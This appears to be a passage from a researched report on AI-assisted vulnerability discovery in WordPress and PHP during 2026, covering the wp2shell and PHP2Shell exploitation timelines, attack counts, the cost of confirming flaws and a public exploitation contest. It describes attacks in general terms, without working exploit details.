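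Another researcher had reported the same flaw to Wordfence before Intruder did. This is more worrying for the owners of those sites than a single discovery, because a criminal could also find a flaw that two people found independently. When Intruder published its account in June, the WordPress store had stopped offering the plugin, but the plugin's maker had not yet released a fix.

Less popular plugins seem to be easier targets. In Sucuri's guest post *The Illusion of a Lock* (2026), one researcher describes using Claude Opus 4.8 to review dozens of small or little-maintained plugins. The researcher confirmed 16 flaws, most of them previously unreported. Some of the plugins run on thousands of sites and go years without a significant update.

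| Search | Plugins examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TrendAI and CHT Security | not given | more than 300 flaws confirmed |
| Otto | 1 | 1 flaw confirmed |
| Pizzey | 200 | 1 flaw published, others undisclosed |
| Sucuri | dozens | 16 flaws confirmed |
| *Plug 'n' Pray* | 287 | no log file exposed by default |

These results can't be combined into a success rate for plugins in general, because *Plug 'n' Pray* looked for one class of flaw in the most closely watched plugins, while Sucuri's researcher looked for many classes in plugins that few people had examined. A flaw in one of these less-examined plugins gives an attacker fewer sites to target. But if searching is cheap enough, an attacker could make up for this by finding flaws in many of them, since a hundred flawed plugins with 1,000 sites each put as many sites at risk as one with 100,000.

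None of these searches can show how many flaws the models overlooked. Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, measured this on four plugins with one known flaw each. They tested six models with five sets of instructions, running each combination three times. Claude Opus 4.6 found the known flaw in 63% of its attempts, and the other models in 35% to 48%. The models missed one of the flaws in all 90 attempts. That flaw existed only if the owner had switched on an optional feature, and the code appeared to clean the visitor's input properly, but a later step undid the protection.

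The models often produced different results when run again on the same plugin. An attacker can repeat the search, but one clean result is poor evidence to a plugin's developer that the code is safe. The models in this test date from early 2026, so newer ones may miss fewer flaws.

Conventional software also finds new plugin flaws. DeepSec's *Catching WordPress 0-Days on the Fly* announced a 2025 talk about one such tool, which watched the official repository for new plugin code and alerted researchers to risky patterns. The tool had already helped them discover zero-days. In a small comparison by Neef and colleagues, the free version of Semgrep, a widely used code scanner, found none of four known flaws, while the language models together found three.

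### The cost of a confirmed flaw

The cost of finding a flaw includes checking the model's results, which took hours in the TrendAI project. Suppose a model run costs $20 and produces one candidate flaw, and a specialist who charges $100 an hour needs an hour to check it. If every candidate is real, each confirmed flaw costs $120, of which $100 pays for the specialist's time.

False alarms raise the price because someone has to pay for checking them too. If a share *f* of the candidates is false, finding one real flaw takes 1/(1 − *f*) candidates on average, so the cost is $120/(1 − *f*). The last column uses the lower end of Yu's range, a check of half an hour:

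| False candidates | Candidates per confirmed flaw | Cost with a one-hour check | Cost with a half-hour check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | $120 | $70 |
| 20% | 1.25 | $150 | $88 |
| 50% | 2 | $240 | $140 |
| 80% | 5 | $600 | $350 |
| 90% | 10 | $1,200 | $700 |

The table assumes that rejecting a false candidate takes as long as confirming a real one. It also counts $20 for every candidate, but Yu's figure is an average per flaw found and may already include the model's failures. If it does, false alarms add only the cost of checking them, and the total at 80% false alarms and an hour per check is $520 instead of $600. Either way, a cheaper model would hardly change the total, but a better automatic test could reduce it severalfold.

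Real false-alarm rates are hard to find. In *Plug 'n' Pray*, only 2 of the 81 findings contained errors, but describing a log file is easier than proving that an attack works. Neef and colleagues received more than 1,600 findings about four plugins and lacked the capacity to check them all. At Yu's 30 to 60 minutes per finding, checking them would have taken 800 to 1,600 hours.

Sucuri's researcher reports that false alarms can be convincing. In one case, Claude rated a database flaw as highly likely to be exploitable. The code did contain a serious mistake, but in the test installation a second mistake in the same plugin happened to block the attack. Claude also made the opposite error by describing a permission check that did not exist. If the researcher had believed it, they could have missed a real weakness.

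Important flaws can still be cheap to find. Searchlight Cyber's *wp2shell* (2026) puts the computing cost of finding the July flaw in WordPress core at about $25. An attacker may also spend less on checking than researchers, who need to explain a flaw accurately to the software's maker and risk their reputation if they are wrong. A criminal only needs to know whether the exploit works, and can often find out in a sandbox without a specialist.

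### From a discovery to an attack

Most flaws are never used in a mass attack. Patchstack judged that 17% of the new WordPress flaws of 2025 had a high risk of mass exploitation, counting both flaws already under attack and flaws it expected attackers to use. Observed attacks on flaws found with AI are rarer still. In July, Poireault (2026) reported in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that attackers had exploited just 1% of such flaws, based on research by the security company VulnCheck.

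At these rates, 300 flaws would include 51 at high risk and three with known attacks. The true number for the TrendAI project could lie well outside that range. Its flaws were supposedly all critical, which would make them more attractive to attackers than average, but the researchers reported them privately, which gives developers a head start on fixing them. The 1% also covers only attacks that someone noticed, and attacks on a plugin with a few hundred users could easily go unnoticed.

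Attackers may have ignored the flaw that preceded Otto's. It had been public since 2 July, and its description gave anyone interested a place to start. As of 14 November, OffSeq, a service that tracks vulnerabilities, had no record of a public exploit or any attack, though it warns that a lack of evidence doesn't mean a flaw is safe.

Published searches probably make success look more common than it is. CyberScoop would have had much less of a story if Otto had found nothing, and nobody knows how many other beginners tried and gave up. If only one six-hour attempt in twenty succeeded, a beginner would need 120 hours on average to find a flaw. TrendAI, Intruder and Sucuri all sell security services, which may add to the distortion. *Plug 'n' Pray* is a rare published search that found no immediate danger. Sucuri's researcher has promised to publish the candidates that failed testing as well,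 which would at least give a false-alarm rate for one project.

This selection matters less for the conclusion that searching is cheap, because a search that finds nothing costs about as much as one that succeeds, and almost anyone can afford 91 cents per plugin. The evidence that many plugins are weak is also fairly strong, since it comes from confirmed flaws and from several independent teams. But the published searches can't show how likely a given plugin is to have an undiscovered flaw.

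These searches also can't show what criminals are doing. Yu told Help Net Security that malicious hackers were already running similar searches "at scale", but his project is evidence only that they could. Attackers still break into sites with stolen passwords and through plugin flaws that are more than a year old, so many may not bother to spend even $20 searching for new ones.

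## The wp2shell attacks on WordPress, July 2026

In July 2026 an AI-assisted search found a vulnerability in WordPress core, and attacks began within hours of the fix. Security researchers call the attack wp2shell. According to Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026), the vulnerability was the first critical one in WordPress core in nearly a decade that let a stranger run code on a site. The attack did not require a particular plugin or theme, and nobody on the site had to click on anything.

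### A ten-hour search

Searchlight Cyber's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026) describes how Adam Kues, a researcher at the security company, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra a clean copy of the WordPress code and asked it to find a way in that needed no login. The model first reported that a stranger could read a site's database. Kues wasn't quite convinced, so he set up an ordinary WordPress site on a remote server and asked the model to steal the administrator's email address, which it did within a couple of minutes.

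Kues then asked whether the flaw could lead to control of the whole site. About four hours later, the model had found a way to create a new administrator account. An administrator can install plugins, which can contain any program, so the account allows remote code execution. The whole exploit took just over ten hours to produce.

wp2shell combines two flaws. One is an SQL injection, which lets a visitor insert commands into a site's database queries. The other lets a request bypass the checks that would normally stop the injection. Neither flaw alone lets an attacker take over the site. Severity scores rate flaws individually, so they are a poor guide to the danger of the combination. Wordfence scores the SQL injection 7.5, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT* gives it only 5.9.

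The search cost about $25, the share of a $200 subscription that Kues used. The price might have been different for someone paying by the token. The figure also excludes his work the next day, when he figured out what the model had done and prepared a report for WordPress. Even so, the cost was far below the $500,000 that, according to Searchlight, exploit brokers pay for such a flaw.

The model read the code, found both flaws and built the exploit, while Kues mostly supplied judgement. He chose the target, prepared the code and wrote the instructions, drawing on his experience of how models cheat, for example by assuming settings no real site would have. He tested the first result, decided to push further, and then reported the flaws instead of selling them.

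Kues is certain that no researcher could have done all this in ten hours without AI, and he doubts that one could have done it in that time even if given the first flaw. Infosecurity Magazine goes further than Kues and says a person would have needed weeks, if not months. Nobody has tested how long a person would take. Kues describes a single successful search, so we can't tell from his account how often the same model would find a flaw in code this heavily examined.

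A separate team of three had also found part of the attack. In its notes for version 7.0.2, WordPress (2026) thanks the team for reporting a database flaw, and Kues for reporting the combination that leads to code execution. WordPress doesn't mention whether the team used AI.

### What a fix gives away

WordPress is open source, so anyone can compare the old code with the new. The changed lines show where the flaw was, and the added check shows what had been missing. The notes for version 7.0.2 list only three revised files, so there was little to search through. Someone studying the changes still has to work out how to reach the flawed code from outside. In this case they also had to get from reading a database to controlling a site, the step that took the model four hours. Searchlight withheld its technical account over the first weekend to make that step harder, but no project can send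 a fix to millions of sites without revealing what it changed.

The attackers could also start reading the fix before any site owner could install it. Jong (2026), who leads security research at Patchstack, reports in *Ninety minutes* that the fix appeared in WordPress's public development code about an hour and a half before the release. He regards that first appearance as the real moment of disclosure.

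### From release to mass attack

WordPress released the fix on Friday 17 July and forced automatic updates on affected sites. Patchstack's sensors recorded the first exploit attempts about 90 minutes later. Wordfence saw its first probe at 23:29 UTC that evening and the first clear attempt to exploit the database flaw 13 minutes after that. Wordfence couldn't tell whether the early requests came from attackers or from researchers testing the flaw.

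Attack traffic was light on Friday 17 July, and Wordfence's *WP2Shell WordPress Exploit Technical Analysis and Real Attack Data* (2026) dates the start of mass exploitation to Saturday 18 July. According to The Next Web's *Hackers are mass-exploiting two WordPress flaws, and AI found the way in*, the first public exploit code stole scrambled passwords, and code that took over the whole site followed as more details leaked. By Sunday, the security company VulnCheck had verified more than two dozen distinct exploits.

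Searchlight published Kues's full account on Monday 20 July, after copies of the exploit had begun to circulate. On the same day Ullrich (2026), in *WordPress Exploitation Underway (CVE-2026-63030)*, confirmed that attacks were in progress. CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities known to be under attack on 21 July and set a 24 July deadline for fixing it. Late on 21 July, some attackers began sending their requests in a form that many firewall rules, including Patchstack's first ones, failed to recognise.

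Patchstack counts 90 minutes to the first attempted attack, while Searchlight Cyber counts just under two days to the first reports of mass campaigns. The second interval is probably more relevant to the owner of a small site, since a handful of probes on Friday night would have missed nearly every site. Neither interval leaves time for a volunteer who checks the site once a month. Both companies sell early protection, so they benefit from reporting short intervals, but Wordfence's independent log supports the same sequence of events.

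The attack counts measure different things:

| Source | Period | Recorded | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchstack | 17 to 22 July | over 65,000 attempts | customers' sites still running a vulnerable version |
| Wordfence | from 17 July to before 16 August | over 11 million attempts | paying customers only, a small share of its users |
| CrowdSec | 20 July to 22 August | 3.1 million signals | machines that share their attack logs |

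Patchstack's total is the smallest but the most useful for judging the danger, because every attempt it counted was on a site that had not updated. Wordfence's firewall also blocks attempts on updated sites, so most of its 11 million may have had no chance of succeeding.

The last row comes from CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-63030 WordPress WP2Shell Exploitation* (2026). CrowdSec first observed an attempt on 20 July, but it switched on its detection rule that same day, so attempts may have begun earlier. The daily number of requests peaked on 26 July and then held roughly steady for a month, while the number of addresses sending them rose from about 1,900 a day to 10,486 on 21 August. CrowdSec thinks the exploit was spreading into many scanning tools. One operator can rent many addresses, so the number of attackers may not have grown fivefold.

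### Three claims about AI

Press coverage of wp2shell conflates the claims that AI found the flaw, that AI helped attackers build exploits from the fix, and that AI ran the attacks. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

The evidence that AI found the flaw is strong. Kues has described the search in detail, and WordPress credits him with the discovery. Two other companies, Calif and Hacktron, reproduced the full exploit before any copies appeared on GitHub, which confirms that it is real. The claim that a model did most of the work depends on Kues's word, and a story about a $25 search is good publicity for Searchlight, but his account includes many details that a reader with the same model could check.

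The evidence that attackers used AI to build exploits from the fix is indirect. The Next Web writes that "AI is helping attackers weaponise it within hours", but its evidence comes from defenders. Jake Knott, a researcher at the security company watchTowr, said that reproducing the flaws with the best models was only a matter of time and tokens, and his team recreated the critical one within minutes. In SecurityWeek's *WP2Shell WordPress Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, watchTowr's founder, Benjamin Harris, says that proofs of concept appeared within hours, when they would once have taken a day or more.

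Criminals can buy access to similar models, so some of them probably did the same, though no published evidence shows it. The speed alone doesn't prove that they used AI, because people have long compared old and new code to find what a fix repaired. Jong calls 90 minutes fast but no longer surprising. He describes how it happens without mentioning AI, saying that one person reads the fix and another turns it into a scanner. After the first weekend, most attackers didn't need to build anything because they could copy a published exploit.

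None of the companies that logged the attacks reports any sign that AI ran them. The traffic looks like the work of scripts. The ten busiest addresses in Wordfence's data sent more than 4 million of the 11 million requests. Most requests Patchstack blocked only tested whether a site was vulnerable, and the complete attack came from just three addresses. Patchstack stops an attack at its first recognisable step, so other attackers may have intended to go further. It is also impossible to tell from request logs who or what wrote the scripts. Still, attackers had little reason to pay for AI agents when one exploit worked on every site with the flaw.

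In this case, therefore, AI helped mainly at the first stage, and it helped a defender. Without Kues's search, the flaws might have stayed unknown for longer, or the three-person team's report might have led to a fix for the database flaw alone. A criminal with the same subscription might also have found the combination and used it before a fix was available. The case can't show which of these was most likely.

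### How many sites were exposed, and how many fell

The full attack worked only on WordPress 6.9 and 7.0, because it needed both a database flaw introduced in 6.8 and a second flaw introduced in 6.9. This reversed the usual pattern, in which outdated sites are at greater risk. A choir's website abandoned on version 6.2 was safe from wp2shell, though still vulnerable to many other attacks, while a site updated to 7.0 was exposed until the July fix arrived.

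Counting vulnerable sites by version number somewhat overstates how many were exposed. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, found that the attack could work only on servers without a certain kind of long-lasting cache, according to CybelAngel's *4 Things we Learned About WP2Shell This Week*. Such caches are more common on busy sites than on cheap shared hosting, so they probably protected few small sites.

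The best available measure is still the consultant Daniel Card's sample, in which fewer than 15% of sites were vulnerable. The Next Web also quotes data from the cloud security company Wiz, in which a quarter of organisations running WordPress had a vulnerable server facing the internet when the flaws became public. Wiz counted organisations, many of which run several sites, so its figure can't be turned into a share of small sites.

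Nobody has published the number of sites that updated automatically. It can't be worked out from Card's sample, because the safe 85% includes sites too old to have the flaws and sites whose owners updated by hand. The companies involved have given only their judgement. CrowdSec believes the forced updates worked for most sites, Wordfence expects that the large majority are no longer vulnerable, and Searchlight says millions were still vulnerable when its advisory came out. All three can be true, because even a few per cent of all WordPress sites would be millions. According to CrowdSec, the sites that missed the update were usually neglected test copies, or sites where someone had turned updates off or the host had locked the version.

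No one has counted compromises either, but there were certainly some. By Sunday 19 July, the security company Hexastrike had told SecurityWeek that it had helped respond to several intrusions. Different groups planted more than 100 administrator accounts on watchTowr's honeypots, which proves that the exploit worked for attackers but doesn't show how many real sites they reached. CrowdSec says that none of its signals is a confirmed compromise.

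Knott warned that any site still unpatched on Monday was probably already compromised. As an estimate, this looks much too high. If there are only 100 million WordPress sites and 10% of them were still vulnerable that Monday, the warning implies some 5 to 10 million compromised sites within three days, several times the 1.44 million instances that Shadowserver linked to SocGholish over three years. Wordfence, a company that cleans infected sites, usually gets more requests for help after a serious flaw in widely used software, but it saw no such surge this time.

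Wordfence gives several reasons for the mild outcome. Researchers found the flaws only two major releases after WordPress introduced them, hosting companies had firewall rules ready, and WordPress pushed the update to sites wherever it could. However, Wordfence's evidence is incomplete because the company hears from owners who notice a problem and can pay for help. A small business's site could have been serving spam since July without the owner noticing, and an attacker with an administrator account can delete the traces.

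### The core releases that followed

WordPress fixed many more core flaws in the following months. News Wire's *AI finds WordPress flaws faster, NZ sites must patch in hours* (2026) counts six security releases with 34 fixes between 17 July and 6 October. In all of 2025, by Patchstack's count, researchers disclosed six new core flaws. The two figures come from different records, but that doesn't explain such a large difference.

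WordPress thanks the finders in its release notes, which makes it possible to count the fixes credited to AI companies or, in Kues's case, to someone known to have used AI:

| Version | Date in 2026 | Security fixes | Credited to AI-assisted finders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0.2 | 17 July | 2 | 1 (Kues) |
| 7.0.3 | 6 August | 12 | 2 (pwn.ai, Anthropic) |
| 7.0.4 | 12 August | 1 | 1 (pwn.ai) |
| 7.1.1 | 17 September | 11 | 3 (Anthropic twice, pwn.ai once) |
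| 7.1.2 | 22 September | 1 | 0 |
| 7.1.3 | 6 October | 7 | 3 (Anthropic) |
| 7.1.4 | 28 October | 12 | 2 (Anthropic) |

That makes 10 of the first 34 fixes, and 12 of 46 with the late October release. pwn.ai, which sells automated security testing, shares its September credit with a named researcher. The count is only a rough guide to AI's part, because the notes name Anthropic without describing its methods and don't list the tools other finders used. About two thirds of reports to Wordfence's bounty programme in the spring involved AI, so AI probably helped find well over a quarter of the flaws fixed in the core.

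Many of these flaws would be of little use in a mass attack. Both flaws that WordPress (2026) credits to Anthropic in version 7.1.1 require an account on the site. In its notes for 7.1.3, WordPress (2026) also credits Anthropic with finding that authors could pin posts to the top of a blog without permission, which is at most a nuisance on a site with one author. pwn.ai's two August finds were more serious. The first, which WordPress fixed in 7.0.3, affected the login page and could in some circumstances lead to code execution without an account. The second also allowed code execution but required an author's account, according to WordPress' *Version 7.0.4* (2026).

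Attackers targeted two of the autumn flaws, neither of which has a known connection with AI. The first was the only flaw fixed in version 7.1.2, released on 22 September. WordPress (2026) rates it critical and credits the researcher Robert Ressl. A stranger could make WordPress load a file it should not have, and on some combinations of server and theme this led to code execution. The flaw went back to version 4.7, so it affected old sites that wp2shell had not.

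News Wire reports that Patchstack recorded the first attempt at 11:49 UTC on the day of the release. WordPress's announcement is timestamped 14:01 UTC, more than two hours later. Most likely, the corrected code was public before the announcement, as it had been in July, and someone was watching for it. If so, an owner who waits for the announcement would update only after attacks had begun. *Critical WordPress Vulnerability Exploited Immediately After Disclosure* (Arghire, 2026) also reports that the first attacks came within hours.

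Within about four hours, attackers were trying to write files to vulnerable servers. By the next day, the traffic had grown more than tenfold and scanning tools were circulating. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-87902* (2026) counted 30,813 IP addresses sending matching requests in the five days from 23 September, about half as many as it counted for wp2shell over 15 days in August. Because CVE-2026-87902 worked only under certain conditions, a larger share of these attempts may have failed than of those using wp2shell.

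The second flaw was in the process that updates WordPress. WordPress (2026) fixed it in version 7.1.4 on 28 October and credited Umut Bayram with reporting it. An attacker needed no account to use it, but could do so only during an update. Arghire reported attempts to exploit it two days after the release.

Rescana's *WordPress Core 7.1.4 Fixes an Unauthenticated Upgrade-Window Race RCE (CVE-2026-119977)* (2026) notes that WordPress rated the flaw low in severity, while Wordfence scored it 8.1, which is high. Any one attempt is unlikely to succeed because the timing is so narrow, but a successful attempt can give the attacker control of the site, and a script can try the next site with almost no extra effort.

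## The PHP2Shell flaws, October 2026

In October 2026 the PHP project fixed two flaws in PHP itself that security researchers call PHP2Shell. About 70% of websites run PHP, so PHP2Shell exposed far more sites than wp2shell had in July. Many people in the security industry expected a wave of hacked sites, but no such wave had appeared by the end of the month, at least partly because the attack was much harder to repeat from one server to the next.

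Both flaws are in how PHP handles memory. After certain errors, PHP could keep using data that was no longer valid, and an attacker who controlled that data might be able to run code on the server without an account. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) lists versions 5.4.0 to 8.5.11 as affected, which is more than a decade of releases. The PHP project rated the flaws 9.2 out of 10 for severity, and watchTowr rated them 10.0.

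### A problem people had already seen

The security firm Calif, which reported the first working attack, traces the idea back to 2004. That year, according to its *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities*, the researcher Stefan Esser found a related memory flaw in PHP and thought it so dangerous that he kept his exploit private. In 2020 someone reported a bug of the same family to the PHP project, but it looked harmless and little came of the report.

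In 2024 the company Quarkslab carried out PHP's first outside security audit in years. It finished the first version of its report, *PHP-SRC audit* (Loayza Meneses, Bossuat and colleagues, 2025), that September and later removed the details of issues that PHP had not yet fixed. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer repairing one of Quarkslab's findings noticed the first signs of the deeper memory problem. The developers could imagine an attack in theory but found no practical way to carry one out, and other flaws with clear consequences seemed more pressing. Calif credits the audit itself with rediscovering the problem.

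The security team drafted several repairs, but one might break existing software, another might give attackers a new way to crash servers, and a third would have required changes to many third-party extensions. The team needed consensus but couldn't agree, and it feared releasing the wrong repair. The few developers who knew that part of PHP well enough had many other duties, so the work stopped and restarted over months. The Foundation calls the delay a structural failure and has begun to reform how the team makes decisions.

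The problem became urgent in the summer of 2026. OpenAI had invited Calif to join Patch the Planet, a programme that gives open-source projects access to its restricted cybersecurity models. Calif began auditing PHP on 30 July and reported a working attack on 11 August. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. Wiz reported further ways to attack it on 24 August, and OpenAI reported more on 18 September. From 11 August, everyone working on security at the Foundation made the fix their top priority, and they eventually worked through weekends and around the clock.

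### What AI added

*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that frontier AI found the flaws before attackers did. The first recorded attack attempt came more than two months after the August reports, which supports the claim. But people had already found the underlying problem. They lacked proof that anyone could exploit it, so other work kept taking priority over the repair. Calif supplied the proof within twelve days of starting its audit.

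The models' share of the credit is harder to judge. Earlier AI searches had missed the attack, including the Foundation's scan of PHP with Anthropic's Claude Mythos earlier in the year. Calif didn't expect to find anything critical because, it says, every lab had already audited PHP extensively with AI. Its breakthrough came after a few days of "asking the right questions" about Esser's old findings, and a researcher who had followed Esser's work since 2004 knew which questions to ask.

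OpenAI reported the flaw on the same day, which suggests that Calif's particular questions were not the only way to find it. But the two discoveries are weaker evidence than two by unconnected groups would be, because both organisations were part of the same programme and probably used similar models. No one knows how Calif's team would have done without AI. The closest comparison is with the PHP developers who knew about the problem in 2024 and found no way to exploit it, but they were looking for a fix and had little time.

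The case gives attackers more reason to look at old, unexplained bugs. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) treats PHP2Shell as a warning about the many flaws lying dormant in ageing software. Whether anyone can exploit a bug depends on the tools available at the time, and the PHP team's decision to set one aside as unexploitable held up for about two years.

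### The leak and the emergency release

PHP has no equivalent of WordPress's forced updates. Hosting companies and the makers of operating systems install new versions, so the project tried to get the fix to the largest hosts before publishing it. This could protect many small sites at once, but it meant that more people had to know about the flaws and keep them secret for ten weeks.

Details of the flaws may have got out before the public leak. One of Amazon's honeypots recorded an attempt to use PHP2Shell on 17 October, four days before the release. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Amazon as saying that the request came from an address on a commercial anonymising network, and that it doesn't know how the sender obtained the exploit. Whittaker thinks a skilled attacker either stole the details or found the flaws independently. Independent discovery would be more worrying, because better secrecy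 could not have prevented it.

The public leak began at about 15:00 UTC on Tuesday 20 October, when the two CVE numbers started circulating online. About seven hours later, one of OffSeq's decoys received a request that looked like an exploit. Between 02:00 and 08:00 UTC on 21 October, Amazon logged more attempts, which varied enough to suggest several attackers. The PHP project had scheduled its emergency release for 14:00 UTC that day, so for nearly a day owners knew of the danger but had no fix to install.

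Some site owners switched their sites off. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter, reports that government agencies and media organisations were among those that responded, and points out that the downtime doesn't show that anyone had hacked the sites. For most visitors, these precautions were probably the only visible effect of the flaws.

*How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) describes the process as in some ways a model for cooperation between researchers and AI companies, but says it broke down at the critical moment. Whittaker, however, says the embargo largely held. They disagree less than it seems, since the embargo gave the big hosts weeks to prepare and failed only near the end. The host DreamHost, for example, told customers that it had applied the updates across its whole network. A small site hosted there, such as a choir's, was safe from these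 two flaws even if its owners had never heard of them.

### Attempts and successes

The news in the days after the release seemed contradictory. On 22 October Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reported that "mass activity" had begun shortly after the release. A week later Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, wrote that GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, had seen at least six successful attacks. Both reports can be right, because the first is about attempts and the second about successes:

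| Source | Period | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffSeq | 20 to 22 October | from nine addresses | impossible on its decoys |
| Delft Threat Intelligence Lab | to 26 October | over 50,000 requests | none reported |
| Adel Karimi's honeypots | to 24 October | not given | 35, on a decoy set up to favour the attack |
| GreyNoise | to 29 October | not given | at least six |
| Dream | mostly 23 to 24 October | a target list of 240 firewalls | 24 firewalls |

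The Delft figures come from SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. The requests came from more than 600 addresses in 70 countries, and the pace was still rising. The busiest hour, on the morning of 26 October, had over 5,100 requests. By then 171 of the addresses had moved from probing to sending code. Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs took this as a sign that somebody thought they had a working attack. He also warned against confusing many attempts, or an exploit that works on one server, with a mass attack that succeeds on many different servers.

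Karimi, who works on detecting attacks at the AI company Perplexity, recorded the first confirmed success. His evidence, dated 24 October, links each of 35 captured requests to a shell (a command line on the server) it had opened. This proves that attackers on the open internet had a working exploit. Karimi says he had configured the decoy to favour the attackers, so his evidence doesn't show that the exploit worked reliably elsewhere.

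Dream, another security company, found the largest group of real victims, though these were network firewalls whose software includes PHP, not websites. The attackers, a suspected Chinese group that also used AI tools, had found about 19,000 of these firewalls online. They narrowed the list to 240 by country, version and exploit, and wrote an exploit for that one product. Dream counted 24 compromised firewalls, although the title of its report says 25 servers. If the group attacked every firewall on its list, its product-specific exploit succeeded only about 10% of the time.

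Researchers withdrew at least one early report of a victim. On 23 October Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, linked an attack on a European government agency to PHP2Shell. It retracted the statement two days later because it could not confirm how the attackers had got in. A break-in at a server that runs PHP is weak evidence that attackers used PHP2Shell, since they have many other ways in.

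The counts could also be too low. The security company CYFIRMA said that a group linked to North Korea was scanning 216 servers slowly, from hijacked machines that it abandoned as soon as anyone blocked them. Such an attacker hardly shows up in a table of requests. SC Media UK notes that a large company might have suffered an attack that nobody had reported yet. This is even more likely for a small business such as a bakery, which may never look at its logs. However, mass exploitation is hard to hide, because thousands of newly hacked small sites would soon have started serving spam and malware, which security companies scan for from outside.

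### Why the attack did not spread

wp2shell relied on a database flaw, which behaves in much the same way on every site. A memory flaw is different, because the attacker needs the right data to be in the right place at the right moment. What a server has in memory depends on its PHP version and settings, and on the requests it has just handled. Tsai passes on a short explanation based on a video by the computer scientist Steve Bagley: the attack has to hit the same slot in memory again, which works on a test machine with no other users, but on a real server each new visitor disturbs the order.

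An attacker can sometimes get round this by tailoring the exploit to a particular server, but that removes the main advantage of a mass attack, which is that one script works on every site. The threat-intelligence company KELA found that hacker groups were excited about PHP2Shell at first but later saw it as difficult or impractical.

AI didn't remove the difficulty of exploiting the PHP2Shell flaws in the first week. Jake Knott of watchTowr, whose team had recreated the critical WordPress flaw within minutes in July, said the entire industry had been "throwing their token budgets at PHP2Shell". He was firm that reliable, indiscriminate exploitation was not happening. Wiz had found no public proof of concept that worked from start to finish against an arbitrary target.

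Private exploits were apparently better. Calif says it found reliable attacks on two common ways of running PHP, and Wiz heard privately from some of its partners about exploits that work on a variety of targets. Dan Guido, chief executive of the security firm Trail of Bits, describes his firm's exploit as "production-grade". According to Calderone, it works under load on standard configurations with the usual memory protections on, and gives the attacker full control of the server. Calderone expects "a much bigger mess" if that holds up and someone uses the exploit against ordinary WordPress sites.

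The difficulty therefore depended partly on the attacker's skill, and one publication could remove much of that difficulty. Whittaker wrote on 30 October that a lot of the internet was still vulnerable, and Arghire reported that many servers run outdated versions of PHP. The explanation about busy servers is little comfort to the owner of a small site either, because a village club's site may get only a few visitors an hour. Nobody has published a comparison of how well the attack works on quiet and busy sites.

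### A public contest

The security researcher James Pavur had read about the emergency but struggled to find any named website that attackers had hacked. *Observations from Running stealmybitcoin.com* (Pavur, 2026) describes the public test he set up. He rented a server for $2.50 a month, put a PHP site on it with the key to a wallet holding $500 in bitcoin, switched off the firewall and invited anyone to break in.

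Tens of thousands of people tried to get the key. During the ten hours for which Pavur had reliable request logs, the server received over 13 million requests, and about 20,000 addresses sent requests that did more than load the home page. Over about 26 hours, PHP crashed about 2,075 times in a way that may reflect partly successful attacks. Only two people started the program that could read the key, and one of them got the key out.

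The winner was a British penetration tester, someone companies pay to attack their systems. The official time was 19 hours, but the winner estimated the work at about three hours, according to Jornal 24 Horas' *Desenvolvedor demonstra ataque com PHP2Shell e vence desafio* (2026). The site had often been unreachable, and at first it had served only a static page, on which the attack could not work.

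Pavur had asked whether anyone could exploit PHP2Shell outside a laboratory. The winner did so over an open internet connection, with an exploit built specifically for that server's configuration. Pavur had also asked whether relatively unskilled attackers could do it with AI and the PHP source code. Pavur's answer is "not yet", because almost everyone who tried had failed.

The contest is the best public test of how hard the attack was. Compared with an attack on a school's website, it was harder in that the crowd kept crashing the server and disturbing its memory, but easier in that contestants knew the site was vulnerable and could keep trying without being blocked. Anyone who already had a general exploit also had a good reason not to reveal it for $500. Pavur doesn't record how many contestants used AI, so the result is better evidence about the crowd as a whole than about what the best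 models could do.

For small sites, the three hours the winner needed matter more than the number of failures. At $100 an hour, that much specialist work would cost $300 per site, probably more than a spammer could earn from most of them. An AI agent that could adapt the exploit to each server for a few dollars could make attacks on small sites profitable. The firewall attacks show that a capable group could already adapt an exploit to a whole product.

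### The flaws that followed

On 23 October, two days after the emergency release, the PHP project announced a third flaw that could let an attacker run code, but only with an unusual combination of server settings and application code. *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Elizabeth Barron, the PHP Foundation's executive director, doesn't expect to find that combination in practical use. The project left the fix for its next routine release and suggested switching off one setting until then. Some administrators had already switched it off as a stopgap against the first two flaws.

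In November PHP fixed seven more critical flaws that allow remote code execution, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026). One of the fixes completed the repair of PHP2Shell, which the October release had left unfinished, so a server last updated in October was still partly exposed. On 23 November, four days after that report, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) described another related flaw, in how PHP handles stored session data.

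Researchers often find more flaws after one is well publicised, because they turn to the same code. Otto's flaw in a WordPress plugin also came from an incomplete repair. As a result, server operators face several urgent updates within five weeks, though only one was in the headlines.

### Compared with wp2shell

More than a month after the emergency release, specialists still disagreed about how to judge it. On 3 December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether "Black October" had been a real emergency or mass hysteria. The absence of mass compromise doesn't answer the question, because updates and the difficulty of the attack both helped prevent it. Whittaker credits both. The contest helps separate their effects, since Pavur's server was deliberately vulnerable and was still compromised only once. In the first week, at least, the difficulty of the attack seems to have protected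 many servers that had not been updated.

The two cases of 2026 differ in almost every respect that matters for small sites:

| | wp2shell | PHP2Shell |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the web exposed | about 6% or less, shortly after the fix | about 70%, before the fix |
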